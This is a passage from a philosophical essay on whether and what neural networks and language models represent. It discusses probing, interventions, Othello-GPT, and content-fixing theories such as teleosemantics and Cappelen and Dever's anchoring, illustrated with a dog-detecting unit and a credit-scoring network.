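Rupert's reply depends on the idea that learning can turn a detector into a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) argues that the main philosophical frameworks can't explain how any system *first* comes to represent, because each assumes at some step that the system already does.

Wu uses a demanding notion of representation. A state must be directed at some target, and later processing must be sensitive to what the state is about, not just to its position in a statistical pattern. The state must also be capable of being wrong, and the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an outside observer.

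The language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking is computation over sentence-like mental symbols, is the clearest case of a theory that assumes a system already has representations. It explains how the symbols combine, but not how the system came to have them. Jerry Fodor, its main defender, argued that nobody can learn a basic concept by testing hypotheses, because the learner would already need the concept to form the hypothesis.

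Wu makes a subtler objection to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain a state's content by what the state was selected to do. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation. But selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only if other parts of the organism already use it as a guide, and Wu thinks teleosemantics needed to explain this sort of use. Wu makes similar objections to three other approaches, including predictive processing, which describes the brain as constantly correcting a model of its surroundings.

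The result is a regress. If an explanation of how a system acquired representation R assumes that the system had an earlier representational organisation R\*, then R\* also needs an explanation, which will assume R\*\*, and so on. Calling R\* innate leaves us to explain how it evolved. Wu thinks that stopping at a physical description doesn't help either, because it doesn't explain why those physical states count as representations. Wu concludes that an adequate theory must describe the system before the change without using any concept that presupposes representation, and must make the change intelligible.

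The argument works well against the language of thought, but it is weaker against learning and selection. When training starts, the dog unit responds to a jumble of things. By chance it is slightly more active for dogs. The algorithm strengthens its connection to the "dog" output because this reduces the error, and adjusts the incoming weights so that the difference grows. In this story later layers "use" the unit only in the sense that their values depend on its value. (People who knew what dogs are labelled the pictures. But evolution could do similar work without labels, if a light-sensitive cell happened to steer an organism towards food.)

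Wu would answer that the story doesn't explain why the finished unit counts as a representation, which is a request for a standard. If we can state a good standard in terms of correlation, causal dependence and selection, then explaining how a system came to meet it also explains how the system came to represent. To continue the regress, Wu would have to show that no such standard is good enough, which a survey of five frameworks can't do. The requirement that errors be failures within the system's own organisation does make a standard harder to find, particularly for a classifier that has finished training and no longer receives correction.

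The problem is about how representation began. A researcher can test whether a unit represents something without solving that problem, just as biologists could tell living things from dead ones without knowing how life began.

Wu also presents language models as possible examples of great skill without representation in the demanding sense. The evidence includes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when familiar word patterns didn't match the logic of a task. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. People also reason less well when a valid conclusion sounds false, and we don't infer that they lack representations. Wu offers the case only as an illustration, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

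### Memorisation as the alternative

Ramsey complained that a non-representational theory had become almost impossible to state. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses one that can be stated and tested, which is that a language model might work as a *look-up table*. Such a table is a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs, and any finite function can take this form. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can answer 7 × 8 without doing any arithmetic, but has no answer for 13 × 12.

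On Yetman's alternative, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- It carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether all four are necessary.

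A look-up table should fail on inputs unlike those it has stored, so the natural test is to give the system such inputs. In one experiment that Yetman discusses, Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. The researchers then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, although many of the positions could not have appeared in its training data.

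Patel and Pavlick ran a different kind of test on a language model already trained on ordinary text. They gave it sixty examples, each pairing a colour name with its numerical code, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. In a second condition, they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code went with a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have seen these pairs before, yet it scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, which destroyed the relations, it scored 13%.

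These results are strong evidence against an exact table, but a more flexible memory might do better. For example, a translation program that sorted words by their letter pairs would put the unfamiliar word "kitty" with "kitten" and return the French *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program compares its input with stored representations of features, so it isn't an alternative to the representational view. That seems too quick, because a store that groups words by spelling might be just a set of letter-pair detectors, and Ramsey would ask what makes them representations.

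Yetman agrees that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system represents anything. He imagines Maha, who is on her way home when she gets a call asking her to collect her children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she succeeds. She may have had a map, on paper or in her head, but she could also have tried every road in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she had failed, she might still have had a map that was slightly wrong, or a good one on a day when the roads were closed.

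### Several theories at once

To find out whether a system represents anything, researchers have to examine its internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) do this without committing to one theory of representation. They collect five conditions from different philosophical accounts and argue that language models' internal states satisfy each: they carry information about the world, help cause the output, take part in reasoning of a kind familiar from everyday psychology, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selective process, in this case training.

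For the first condition, they rely on Othello-GPT's internal activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares (black, white or blank) from these activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, even though nobody had told the model that there was a board. The probe results suggest how the model made legal moves in unfamiliar positions, and they are better evidence for a representation than the legal moves alone.

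We can conclude that language models represent without knowing which leading theory of representation is true only if the same states satisfy the conditions of all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein draw their evidence from several studies, using the Othello boards as their example of information and work on colours and directions as their evidence of shared structure. If a theory requires both, finding a state that carries information in one model and a state with the right structure in another doesn't show that either is a representation. The evidence for selection has a similar gap. Training shapes a whole network, so a defender of teleosemantics will want to know which states it favoured and what it favoured them for doing.

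Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding works in the opposite direction, from conditions that philosophers widely accept to experiments that could test them. One of her examples is BERT, an older language model, classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented "waltzes".

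Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property Z, such as part of speech:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about Z.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent Z for some input.

She describes these as building blocks for a theory and doesn't insist that they are necessary and sufficient. Showing that a system uses information about Z helps explain its successes, while misrepresentation would explain some of its failures.

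Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria and rejects the third, pointing out that a representation's accuracy doesn't always match its user's success. An accurate map can lead to failure if the driver holds it upside down, and a map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. These examples count against inferring errors from failures, but they don't show that a state that could never be inaccurate would be a representation. They therefore don't refute Dretske's argument that representing requires the possibility of error.

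### What a probe can show

A probe tests for information. Harding explains why with an inequality. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z|h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

A probe's average loss L, its penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, can't be lower than H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activations are known, so I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L. If Z has two equally common values, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about Z.

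The inequality gives only a minimum for how much information is present. A probe with a high loss may be too weak to extract information that is there. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which an adult can surely follow any clues a child can, and may also succeed where the child gets stuck.

A successful probe can mislead because it may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of Othello moves from the activations, learn the rules of the game from its own training, and work out the board, even if the model represented only the moves. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small. They can also run the *control tasks* that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which they train the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. A probe that does well on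 the random labels has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the model represents them. Even a small probe that passes this check may be picking up information that no later layer uses.

The probe may also have found a different property. Levinstein and another colleague, Herrmann, tested this in a study that Yetman describes. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using activations from Meta's language model LLaMA as it processed six sets of statements. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that had found truth should have worked on the negated statements too, so these probes had probably found some other property that correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that the activations still carry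 information about truth, if only indirectly. He is right, but this supports only the claim that the model carries the information.

Finally, a match can be a coincidence, and coincidences are more likely in large networks. Suppose we show ten pictures, five of them of dogs, to a layer of 10,000 units that turn on and off at random. Each unit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels perfectly, so we should expect about ten perfect "dog detectors". According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a property grows with the size of the model. Other researchers had reported that the internal codes of different models become more alike as the models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the growth in chance matches, much of this similarity disappeared. Testing a probe on new examples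 removes many of these coincidences, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem with the truth probes, which failed only on different kinds of sentences.

### What an intervention can show

Researchers can test whether a system uses the information in its activations by intervening on them. On Harding's definition, the system uses the information about Z if reducing it, without changing the other information in the activations, makes the system's output worse in an expected way.

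The last condition matters because an intervention can make a model perform worse without removing the intended information. Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should become unsure which form to choose, and might give each 50%. If it gave "was" 99% instead, it might do worse on the task, but it would still be treating the subject as singular, so the intervention would have damaged something else.

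This kind of damage is the main source of false positives. The same activations can carry information about many properties, so a change meant to remove information about grammatical number may also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay about the same after the change. Nobody can check every property, so the evidence is a matter of degree. False negatives can also occur, because the researcher may remove the information in the form her probe detects but leave intact another form that the network uses.

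An intervention can also put a network into a state that it never enters on its own. If a unit normally takes values between 0 and 5 and an experimenter sets it to 40, later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. The output will probably change, but this may be only because the network breaks down under unfamiliar conditions. Even setting a unit to zero can be drastic if the unit is always active. Experimenters can reduce the risk by making the smallest change that has the intended effect on the probes, and by comparing it with random changes of the same size. If the random changes do as much harm, the result is not evidence about Z in particular.

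The Othello study included an intervention of this kind. The researchers edited the model's activations so that the probes decoded a different board, for example one with a black piece changed to white. The model then tended to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. Because the model's own output followed the edit, this answers much of the worry that the probes were computing the board themselves. The model's predictions also fitted edited boards that no legal game could produce. If the edits had merely disrupted the network, its errors would have been unrelated to them.

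### Testing the dog unit

The dog unit meets the information criterion on the 200 pictures, provided the result holds for new ones. The researcher only has to check whether the unit is active, so a separate probe is unnecessary.

Disabling the unit lowered the network's accuracy on dogs by 33 percentage points. Before counting this as evidence of use, she should disable other units of similar activity to see whether accuracy falls as much, and check the network's accuracy on cars and chairs. She should also try setting the unit to its average value instead of zero. If the other units make little difference, accuracy on cars and chairs is unaffected, and the average value lowers accuracy on dogs almost as much as zero does, then the unit meets the use criterion as well. The network still classifies 61% of the dog pictures correctly without the unit, so it must have other ways to recognise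 a dog.

Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activations. The experimenter takes an input that the network gets wrong, changes the activations so that probes read the true value of Z, and sees whether the output improves. For the sentence about waltzes, she would change the activations so that probes read "noun" and see whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence.

For the dog unit, she first has to decide what Z is. Z could be *dog*, *fluffy animal* or *dog-like texture*, because these mostly occur together in her collection. Suppose one of the four other pictures that activated the unit shows an alpaca, and the network classified it as a dog. If Z is *dog*, the unit is wrong about this picture, and correcting the error means turning the unit off. If Z is *fluffy animal*, the unit is right. If Z is *dog-like texture*, whether the unit is right depends on the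 alpaca's coat.

Turning the unit off won't tell us which explanation is right. We would expect the network to then give the right answer, "alpaca", whether the unit had misrepresented the alpaca as a dog or had correctly registered a fluffy animal and later layers had relied on it too heavily. In the second case, the experimenter would have improved the output by giving those layers false information.

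Yetman's standard, which has no misrepresentation criterion, gives an answer sooner, but the answer is odd. On these pictures, the unit carries exploitable information about dogs, fluffy animals and dog-like textures, and it is part of the mechanism behind behaviour related to all three. Unless further tests show that the behaviour is robust for only one of these properties, the unit seems to represent all of them. The alpaca picture would then be both an error and not an error.

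So the researcher can tell her colleague that the unit carries information about dogs and that the network uses it to classify them. If he asks whether the unit could be wrong, she can't yet apply the test, because she doesn't know which of the three properties it would be wrong about.

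## Choosing the rule that fixes content

A content-fixing rule determines whether the dog unit stands for dogs, fluffy animals or a texture. Until that is settled, the unit's response to an alpaca can't count as an error.

The obvious rule, that a state represents whatever causes it, would make error impossible, as it was for the thermometer with a hole in it. Dogs activate the unit, but so did the alpaca and three other pictures with no dog in them. Under this rule, the unit represents *dog or alpaca or* whatever those three pictures show, and all 99 pictures that activated it count as correct. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, and Landau and Keren argue that any serious theory of representation has to solve it.

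Choosing only the condition that correlates best with the state doesn't help, as we saw with StopSignDetector's light. Given activity in the unit, the probability of a dog is 95/99, or about 0.96, while the probability of a dog or any of the other four subjects is 1.

Shea adds that a brain state usually correlates best with other brain states. A person's belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that they have been thinking about food than that the milk is there. A correlation also doesn't have to be strong to matter, since an animal may benefit from fleeing at a signal that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is near.

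A rule also has to specify which point on the causal chain the unit represents, because light from the dog and the pixels of the photograph come between the dog and the unit. It must specify which of the dog's properties the unit represents too, since the dog is also brown, furry and a medium-sized physical object.

### Reading content off the computation

For some programs, the steps of the computation seem to settle what the output means. Cappelen and Dever describe a short program that checks whether a number is prime. Given 5009, it divides by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no exact divisor, and prints "5009 is a prime number". Having no such divisor is what makes a number prime, so the steps test for primeness, and the output means that the number passed. The output can also be false. If a faulty chip spoiled the division by 71, the program would print that 5041 is prime, even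 though 5041 is 71 × 71.

Even here, the steps alone don't fix the content. The explanation assumes that a symbol in the code stands for division, as the book acknowledges in a footnote, and that the numerals stand for their usual numbers. Suppose that, as in Egan's adding machine, we read every numeral as twice its usual value. On that reading, the program tries the even numbers from 4 to 10,016 and determines that 10,018 is twice a prime. The steps fit this reading equally well, so something else, such as the way people use numerals, has to rule it out.

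SmartCredit is in a much worse position. The bank shows Lucie a diagram of ten layers with 128 units each and about 150,000 connections. She points to 13,483, the output of a unit in the middle, and asks what it shows about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She could follow every multiplication without finding a step that tests for risk, because nobody wrote a definition of risk into the program. If the steps do test for something, it may be a disjunction of input patterns too long for anyone to state.

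Cappelen and Dever think that what a system represents depends largely on its history and social surroundings, a view called *externalism*. They conclude that the network is the wrong place to look, or at least the wrong place to look first. They compare looking there to studying a banknote's atoms, molecules and threads to learn what makes it valuable, when its value depends on what people do with banknotes.

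The banknote shows only that some properties work this way. A better argument is that human brains are also networks too complicated to follow, and philosophers have made progress on human meaning by looking outside the brain. But this approach suits some states better than others, since the output "550" is surrounded by a bank, a loan market and a body of law, while the unit that produced 13,483 has hardly any social context.

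### Anchoring by training

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives an externalist account of names. Parents name their baby Richard Feynman. Friends pick up the name from the parents, and others pick it up from the friends. Eventually somebody who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can use the name to talk about him. The naming is an *anchoring* event, which first ties the word to the person. After that, each new speaker has to intend to use the word for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain of use. On this account, a speaker's beliefs about Feynman can be badly wrong and still be about him.

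SmartCredit has never named anything. It can't point at a risky borrower, and it has no intentions about how to use a word. Cappelen and Dever therefore ask what in its history could do the same job at a more abstract level. Their answer is its training, in which programmers labelled past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk" and a scoring function compared the network's verdicts with the labels. On this proposal, SmartCredit's output comes to stand for high risk because the scoring rewarded agreement with that label. (How the output refers to Lucie, and attributes the risk to her, needs a further account.)

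The proposal depends on labels, or on something that plays the same role, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model that learns by predicting text. Some labels may also be wrong. In the book, a programmer called Pat goes through old bank records and labels the people who defaulted as high risk. She mistakenly gives the same label to three people who repaid, A, B and C. Suppose there are 3,000 borrowers in all (an invented total). Which property has the training anchored the output to?

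One version of the rule picks the property that the cases with the same label actually share. "High risk" fits only 2,997 of the labels, whereas "high risk or one of A, B and C" fits all 3,000, so on this version the output means the second. Another version picks the property that Pat intended to mark, which is being high risk.

If A applied for another loan and SmartCredit called her high risk, the shared-property rule would make the output correct just because Pat once made a slip. This is the disjunction problem again, with labels in place of causes. Nothing in the rule limits the list to three names, either. A complete list of the people Pat marked high risk would also fit every label. If "high risk" meant being one of the people on that list, SmartCredit would be wrong whenever it called a new applicant high risk.

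The intended-property rule gives a more sensible answer, but it gets the content from Pat's mind. That may be acceptable for a tool somebody built on purpose, but it is less convincing when Pat runs short of records and makes up some borrowers. No fact settles whether a fictional person is a bad risk, so her labels on those cases reflect only what she *thinks* would be risky. If all 3,000 borrowers were fictional and Pat knew nothing about lending, her good intentions would seem weak grounds for saying that SmartCredit represents risk. She also had no intentions about the unit that produced 13,483.

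Kripke's chain of speakers is also hard to reproduce. If someone trains a network to recognise ducks and sends a copy to someone else, the copy is presumably about ducks too. But suppose an engineer takes a network trained on Pacific black ducks and recalculates its weights from a description of an eider's colouring, using no new photographs. The new network picks out eiders quite reliably, though nobody trained it on one.

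Cappelen and Dever also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better at finding cancer than the people who labelled its examples. It might instead come to detect a sounder medical category that only partly overlaps with what doctors now call cancer, or a pattern in blood chemistry that interests nobody. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that in many such cases there is no answer yet about what the system represents, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to treat these systems.

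### What a state is for

Teleological theories hold that a state's function determines its content. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Ruth Millikan applies the same idea to representations by looking at what *consumes* them, meaning whatever acts in response to them.

Her best-known case is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. For example, two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flying to that spot after such a dance helped the hive when there was nectar there, so the dance means that there is nectar there, and it is false if the nectar has gone.

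How often the dance succeeds doesn't matter much. Few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilisation is still their function. This is why the theory handles the disjunction problem better than a theory based on correlation does. False alarms did nothing to keep the dance in existence, so they aren't part of its content.

Fodor objected that functions are not specific enough to fix content. A frog snaps at passing flies. Suppose that, where frogs evolved, all and only the small, dark, flying things were flies. Then "catching flies" and "catching small, dark, flying things" seem equally good descriptions of what the frog's state is for. But they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, it has made a mistake if its state means *fly*, but not if its state means *small, dark, flying thing*.

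Millikan's defenders can reply that the frog survived because the things it caught were food, and that being small and dark didn't make them nourishing. This is a good reply, but it supports the content *frog food* at least as well as *fly*.

#### Three ways to acquire a function

SmartCredit has no evolutionary history. Shea keeps the link between content and function but allows functions to come from more recent events. He recognises three processes that can stabilise what a system does:

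- *Natural selection* has favoured systems that produce the outcome.
- *Learning with feedback* has made the system more disposed to produce it, as when a child claps because clapping has made a parent smile.
- *An organism's own persistence* has depended on it. A bacterium that tumbles away from harmful chemicals survives, and so is still there to tumble again.

The outcome must also be robust, meaning the system reaches it from various starting points and despite disturbances. An outcome that is both robust and stabilised is a *task function*.

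The persistence process covers only organisms, so it gives no functions to a server that repairs its own faults. For most artificial systems, learning is the process that matters. Shea also lets deliberate design create task functions, because engineers could build a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, and no feedback would encourage that behavior. But a function created by design still relies on content that comes from people.

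One of his examples, a machine that moves along a line, shows how a history of feedback makes failure possible. Register r tracks the machine's position on the line, and register t holds a target value. The machine calculates t − r and drives its wheels until the difference is zero. At first t changes at random from time to time. Then the machine happens to stop at a power point and recharge, which fixes t at its current value. From then on, the machine heads for the power point wherever it starts. If noise in r makes it stop early, it has failed because r misrepresented its position.

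Suppose an earthquake in a workshop happens to assemble an identical machine, and a jolt then changes its t so that it heads somewhere new. Shea thinks that until the machine has a history of recharging somewhere, nothing determines whether it has gone wrong or just has a new destination.

The earthquake machine resembles Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. On the older teleological theories, Swampman never has contentful thoughts, while on Shea's he starts to acquire them as he learns. But a finished classifier no longer learns. If a random number generator happened to produce SmartCredit's exact weights, the copy would give Lucie the same 550, but on a theory of this kind the number would mean nothing until somebody adopted the copy for a purpose. Those who find this absurd will look for a rule that depends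 less on history. Shea would answer that content serves to explain success and failure, and that this copy has no task to succeed or fail at.

Shea's account deals fairly well with Pat's three slips. Training did reward SmartCredit for calling A high risk, but he counts only systematic stabilisation, and three isolated slips in 3,000 labels look like accidents. A consistent bias would be harder to dismiss. In the book's first description of the training, the target scores came from human credit assessors. If those assessors habitually marked down people who rented their homes, the feedback would have systematically rewarded SmartCredit for doing the same. Training might then have stabilised agreement with the assessors. Lucie's score of 550 could represent her chance of repaying or the score a human assessor would have given her, and choosing between these is no easier than deciding whether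 the frog represents a fly or a small, dark, flying thing.

### Structural correspondence

A street map works partly because the distances between marks on the paper mirror the distances between places in the town. This is a structural correspondence, a mapping in which relations among representations mirror relations among the things they represent. The idea suits neural networks because their activation vectors are at varying distances from one another. Paul Churchland applied it to faces, proposing that the pattern of similarities among a set of mental representations determines which individuals they refer to.

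Correspondence alone can't fix what a unit represents, because the unit's values correspond to too many things. Suppose one of SmartCredit's units takes the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for three applicants. Their incomes may rise in the same order, but so may their ages and the lengths of their surnames. We could also pair the three values with three mountains, from shortest to tallest.

States can mirror things even if the states have no natural ordering. We can pair any n states with any n things, choose a relation among the things, such as being taller than, and call one state "linked" to another whenever the first state's partner is taller than the second's. The links then mirror the relation because we defined them to do so. Every set of states therefore corresponds to every set of things of the same size, usually in many ways.

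The usual repair is to require that later processing use the relation that does the mirroring. A walker who turns left because the line on the map does is using the line's shape. Similarly, if SmartCredit's score rises steadily with the value of the unit, the system is using the order of the values, while the "links" we invented for the mountains have no effect on the score. But this requirement doesn't settle whether the unit represents income or age if both come in the same order. For that, we would need to know which of the two explains why the arrangement helped SmartCredit do its task. Shea's pluralist account therefore treats correspondence as only one ingredient of a theory, which fixes content only when it helps to explain a task function.

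The point also bears on the finding that the internal codes of different models become more alike as the models grow. Huh and colleagues measured how similar each model's internal states are for each pair of inputs, then compared these similarities between models. The trend held even when one model handled pictures and the other text. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is that the models are converging because they are all approximating the same underlying reality.

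Landau and Keren reply that agreement between two arrangements doesn't show what either is about. Suppose two models place photographs of huskies close to photographs of wolves. They may do so because the animals look alike or because both sets of photographs have snow in the background, and the similarities would match in either case. Comparing arrangements also leaves out how the models use them, which is what made correspondence a plausible rule.

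### Content and the interpreter

Another group of rules starts with the interpreter. Davidson thought that if someone's choices are consistent enough, we can model them as coming from preferences and more or less confident beliefs. He also thought that being interpretable in this way is a large part of what it is to have beliefs.

Daniel Dennett's version compares ways of predicting behaviour. Ryder illustrates it with a thermostat that contains a strip of two metals. We could predict its behaviour from the way metals expand, which is the physical stance. It is simpler to assume that somebody designed it to keep the room at a set temperature, which is the design stance. In the *intentional stance*, we assume that the thermostat wants the room at that temperature and believes that it is too hot. This makes our predictions no simpler or more accurate than the design stance does, so it is not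 justified.

By this test, SmartCredit looks much like the thermostat. Knowing that it was built to score people as the assessors did lets us predict its outputs about as well as assuming that it believes Lucie will default and wants to warn the bank. A chess program is a better candidate, since assuming that it wants to win helps us predict moves we could not calculate from its weights.

Dennett doesn't regard such beliefs as fictions, because the patterns that make the prediction work are really there. But, as with the Labrador that fetches its leash, no particular internal state has to underlie a belief. The intentional stance can support the claim that "the program thinks its queen is in danger", but not the claim that a certain direction in the ninth layer represents the danger.

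Egan's gloss does apply to particular states, but it varies with the theorist's purposes. Suppose researchers find a direction in SmartCredit's fourth layer that correlates with both ethnicity and neighbourhood. A lawyer bringing a discrimination case might say it represents ethnicity, while an engineer studying regional house prices might say it represents neighbourhood. The mathematics and the correlations are the same under both descriptions.

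Correlations limit the gloss, since nobody has a reason to mention giraffes when describing a direction that has nothing to do with them. Where the correlations allow more than one gloss, the choice depends on the purpose of the description. That is tolerable while the lawyer and the engineer work separately. But if the bank's own lawyer adopts the engineer's description in court, the judge will want to know which description is correct, and on this view there may be no further fact that settles it. The two sides can still argue about what the network does to applicants, which may be more useful anyway.

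### Two scores and two contents

Someone who has settled on anchoring still has to choose among versions of it. One choice concerns the scoring function. SmartCredit doesn't simply call a borrower high risk. It gives a probability, such as 0.8, and there are several ways to score a probability against a label. Let Lᵢ be the probability of high risk that it gives to borrower i, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 if it is "low risk". For n borrowers, two common scores are:

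Brier score = (1/n) Σ (Lᵢ − Aᵢ)²

Log-loss = −(1/n) Σ [Aᵢ log Lᵢ + (1 − Aᵢ) log(1 − Lᵢ)]

A lower score is better on both measures. Cappelen and Dever consider a borrower who is high risk, and compare the penalties for a network that gives "high risk" a probability of 0.01 with those for one that gives it 0.001. The logarithms are base 10.

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty |
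|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

These Brier figures add the squared errors for "high risk" and "low risk", so they are twice what the formula gives, but their ratio is the same. The second answer is wrong with greater confidence. Its Brier penalty is less than 2 per cent higher, while its log-loss penalty is 50 per cent higher. The Brier penalty can never exceed 2, but log-loss has no upper limit. Training with log-loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid confident mistakes.

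To argue that different scores can lead to different contents, the book supposes that SmartCredit is bad at judging bitcoin speculators and often confidently wrong about them. It considers two properties that the output might stand for: being *high risk*, and being *either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who isn't one*. Every speculator has the second property, safe or not. The book also considers two versions of the anchoring rule, one using the Brier score and the other using log-loss. Each picks the simplest property that reliably gives a low score when compared with the labelled facts. The book stipulates that the Brier rule picks *high risk* and the log-loss rule picks the disjunctive property.

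They don't derive this result, but we can construct a case where scoring SmartCredit's outputs against each property would produce it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants are speculators who are in fact safe. SmartCredit is almost perfect on the other 980, but gives each of the 20 a probability of 0.999 of being high risk. If the output means *high risk*, these errors add 20 × 1.996/1,000, or about 0.04, to the average Brier penalty, and 20 × 3/1,000, or 0.06, to the average log-loss. If it means the disjunctive property, the 20 cases add almost nothing to either score, because all 20 applicants have that property. Suppose also that a score counts as low when it is below 0.05. Under the Brier score, *high risk* meets this threshold and is chosen because it is simpler. Under log-loss, it doesn't meet the threshold, so the disjunctive property is chosen instead.

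The result depends on the numbers chosen, and neither rule sets the limit at 0.05 or requires the same limit for both scores. It also depends on the direction of the errors. If SmartCredit had confidently called risky speculators safe, it would have been wrong about them on either reading, and the disjunctive property would have scored no better. So the example shows that the choice of score *could* affect what the output means, but not that any real credit model is like this.

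### Choosing by what we come to know

If two versions of a rule give different contents, we need a principle for choosing between them. Cappelen and Dever take theirs from Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), which illustrates it with a story about a man who judges character by faces.

Alex sees Bea, studies her features and says, "She is honest, patient and brave." (The original example uses the letters F, G and H instead of named traits.) Bea is none of these things. By chance, Ceres, a woman in New Zealand whom Alex has never met, is all three. Alex also believes the person he is talking about is in front of him. Who does his "she" refer to?

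Alex is obviously talking about Bea, but if the best interpretation is the one that makes most of his beliefs true, "she" refers to Ceres, since that gives him three true beliefs and one false one. Williamson's solution is to maximise knowledge instead of true belief. If "she" is Ceres, Alex knows nothing about her, because his three true beliefs are true by luck. If "she" is Bea, he knows one thing, that she is in front of him, because he can see her. Reading character from a face, unlike seeing, isn't a way of getting knowledge about a person. The principle also explains why causal connections matter so much to reference, since we get most of our knowledge about things through them.

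Williamson was concerned with what the person being interpreted knows. Cappelen and Dever change this to what the *interpreter* knows, because they think the main point of assigning contents to AI systems is to increase our own knowledge. On their view, we should choose the rule under which we learn most from a system's outputs.

The principle gives some protection against the disjunction problem, because it favours a content that the system gets right often enough for us to rely on and that is informative enough to be worth knowing. A long disjunction is easy to get right but carries little information. If "550" meant that Lucie was high risk or a speculator or one of A, B and C, it would seldom be false, but the bank could hardly use it to make a decision.

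When applied to the two scores, it gives different answers in different places. Where speculators are common, the *high risk* reading makes many outputs false, so the disjunctive reading may give us more knowledge. Where they are rare, the *high risk* reading does better because it is more informative, since anyone who is high risk also has the disjunctive property, but not the other way round. The answer also depends on how we use the output. Lucie being high risk is a good reason to refuse her a loan, but her being *either* high risk *or* a speculator is not. Where a confident mistake would be terrible, as with a system that judges guilt, the authors think the log-loss version will tend to serve us better.

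They accept that content can therefore vary with the interpreter's aims. In another of their examples, a system takes in data on the whole American economy and reports on "the economy". Over time, its algorithms come to rely mainly on the data from California, so its forecasts are now most accurate for California but still decent for the country. They say that whether its reports are about the Californian or the national economy may depend on whether we care more about precision or generality.

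Many readers will find this proposal hard to accept. Suppose two banks run copies of SmartCredit with the same weights and training, and one of the banks is in a city full of bitcoin speculators. Both copies give Lucie a score of 550, but on this proposal the score could mean different things at the two banks. Either bank might even change what its scores mean by adopting a new lending policy, without any change to the network. We usually think that new interests change which facts we care about but leave the meaning of an existing report unchanged.

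The interpreter's interests help to choose the rule, but the rule then assigns content based on the system's training, which limits what an output can mean. Nothing in SmartCredit's training will make "550" mean that Lucie is a giraffe, even if an interpreter wants it to. The two banks will also agree about most applicants, because the rival contents differ only over safe speculators.

It is less clear whose knowledge should count. The authors say ours, not the machine's, but "we" includes both the bank and Lucie. The bank wants to sort thousands of strangers and can tolerate a few errors, while Lucie wants to know whether the number is true of her.

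## Telling rival contents apart by experiment

The researcher studying the dog unit still has three candidates for its content: *dog*, *fluffy animal* and *dog-like texture*. She can't tell which is right from her 200 pictures, so she needs pictures that fit some of the candidates but not others.

| Picture | If the unit means *dog* | If it means *fluffy animal* | If it means *dog-like texture* |
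|---|---|---|---|
| a poodle | on | on | on |
| a hairless dog | on | off | off |
| an angora rabbit | off | on | off |
| a cushion covered in imitation dog fur | off | off | on |

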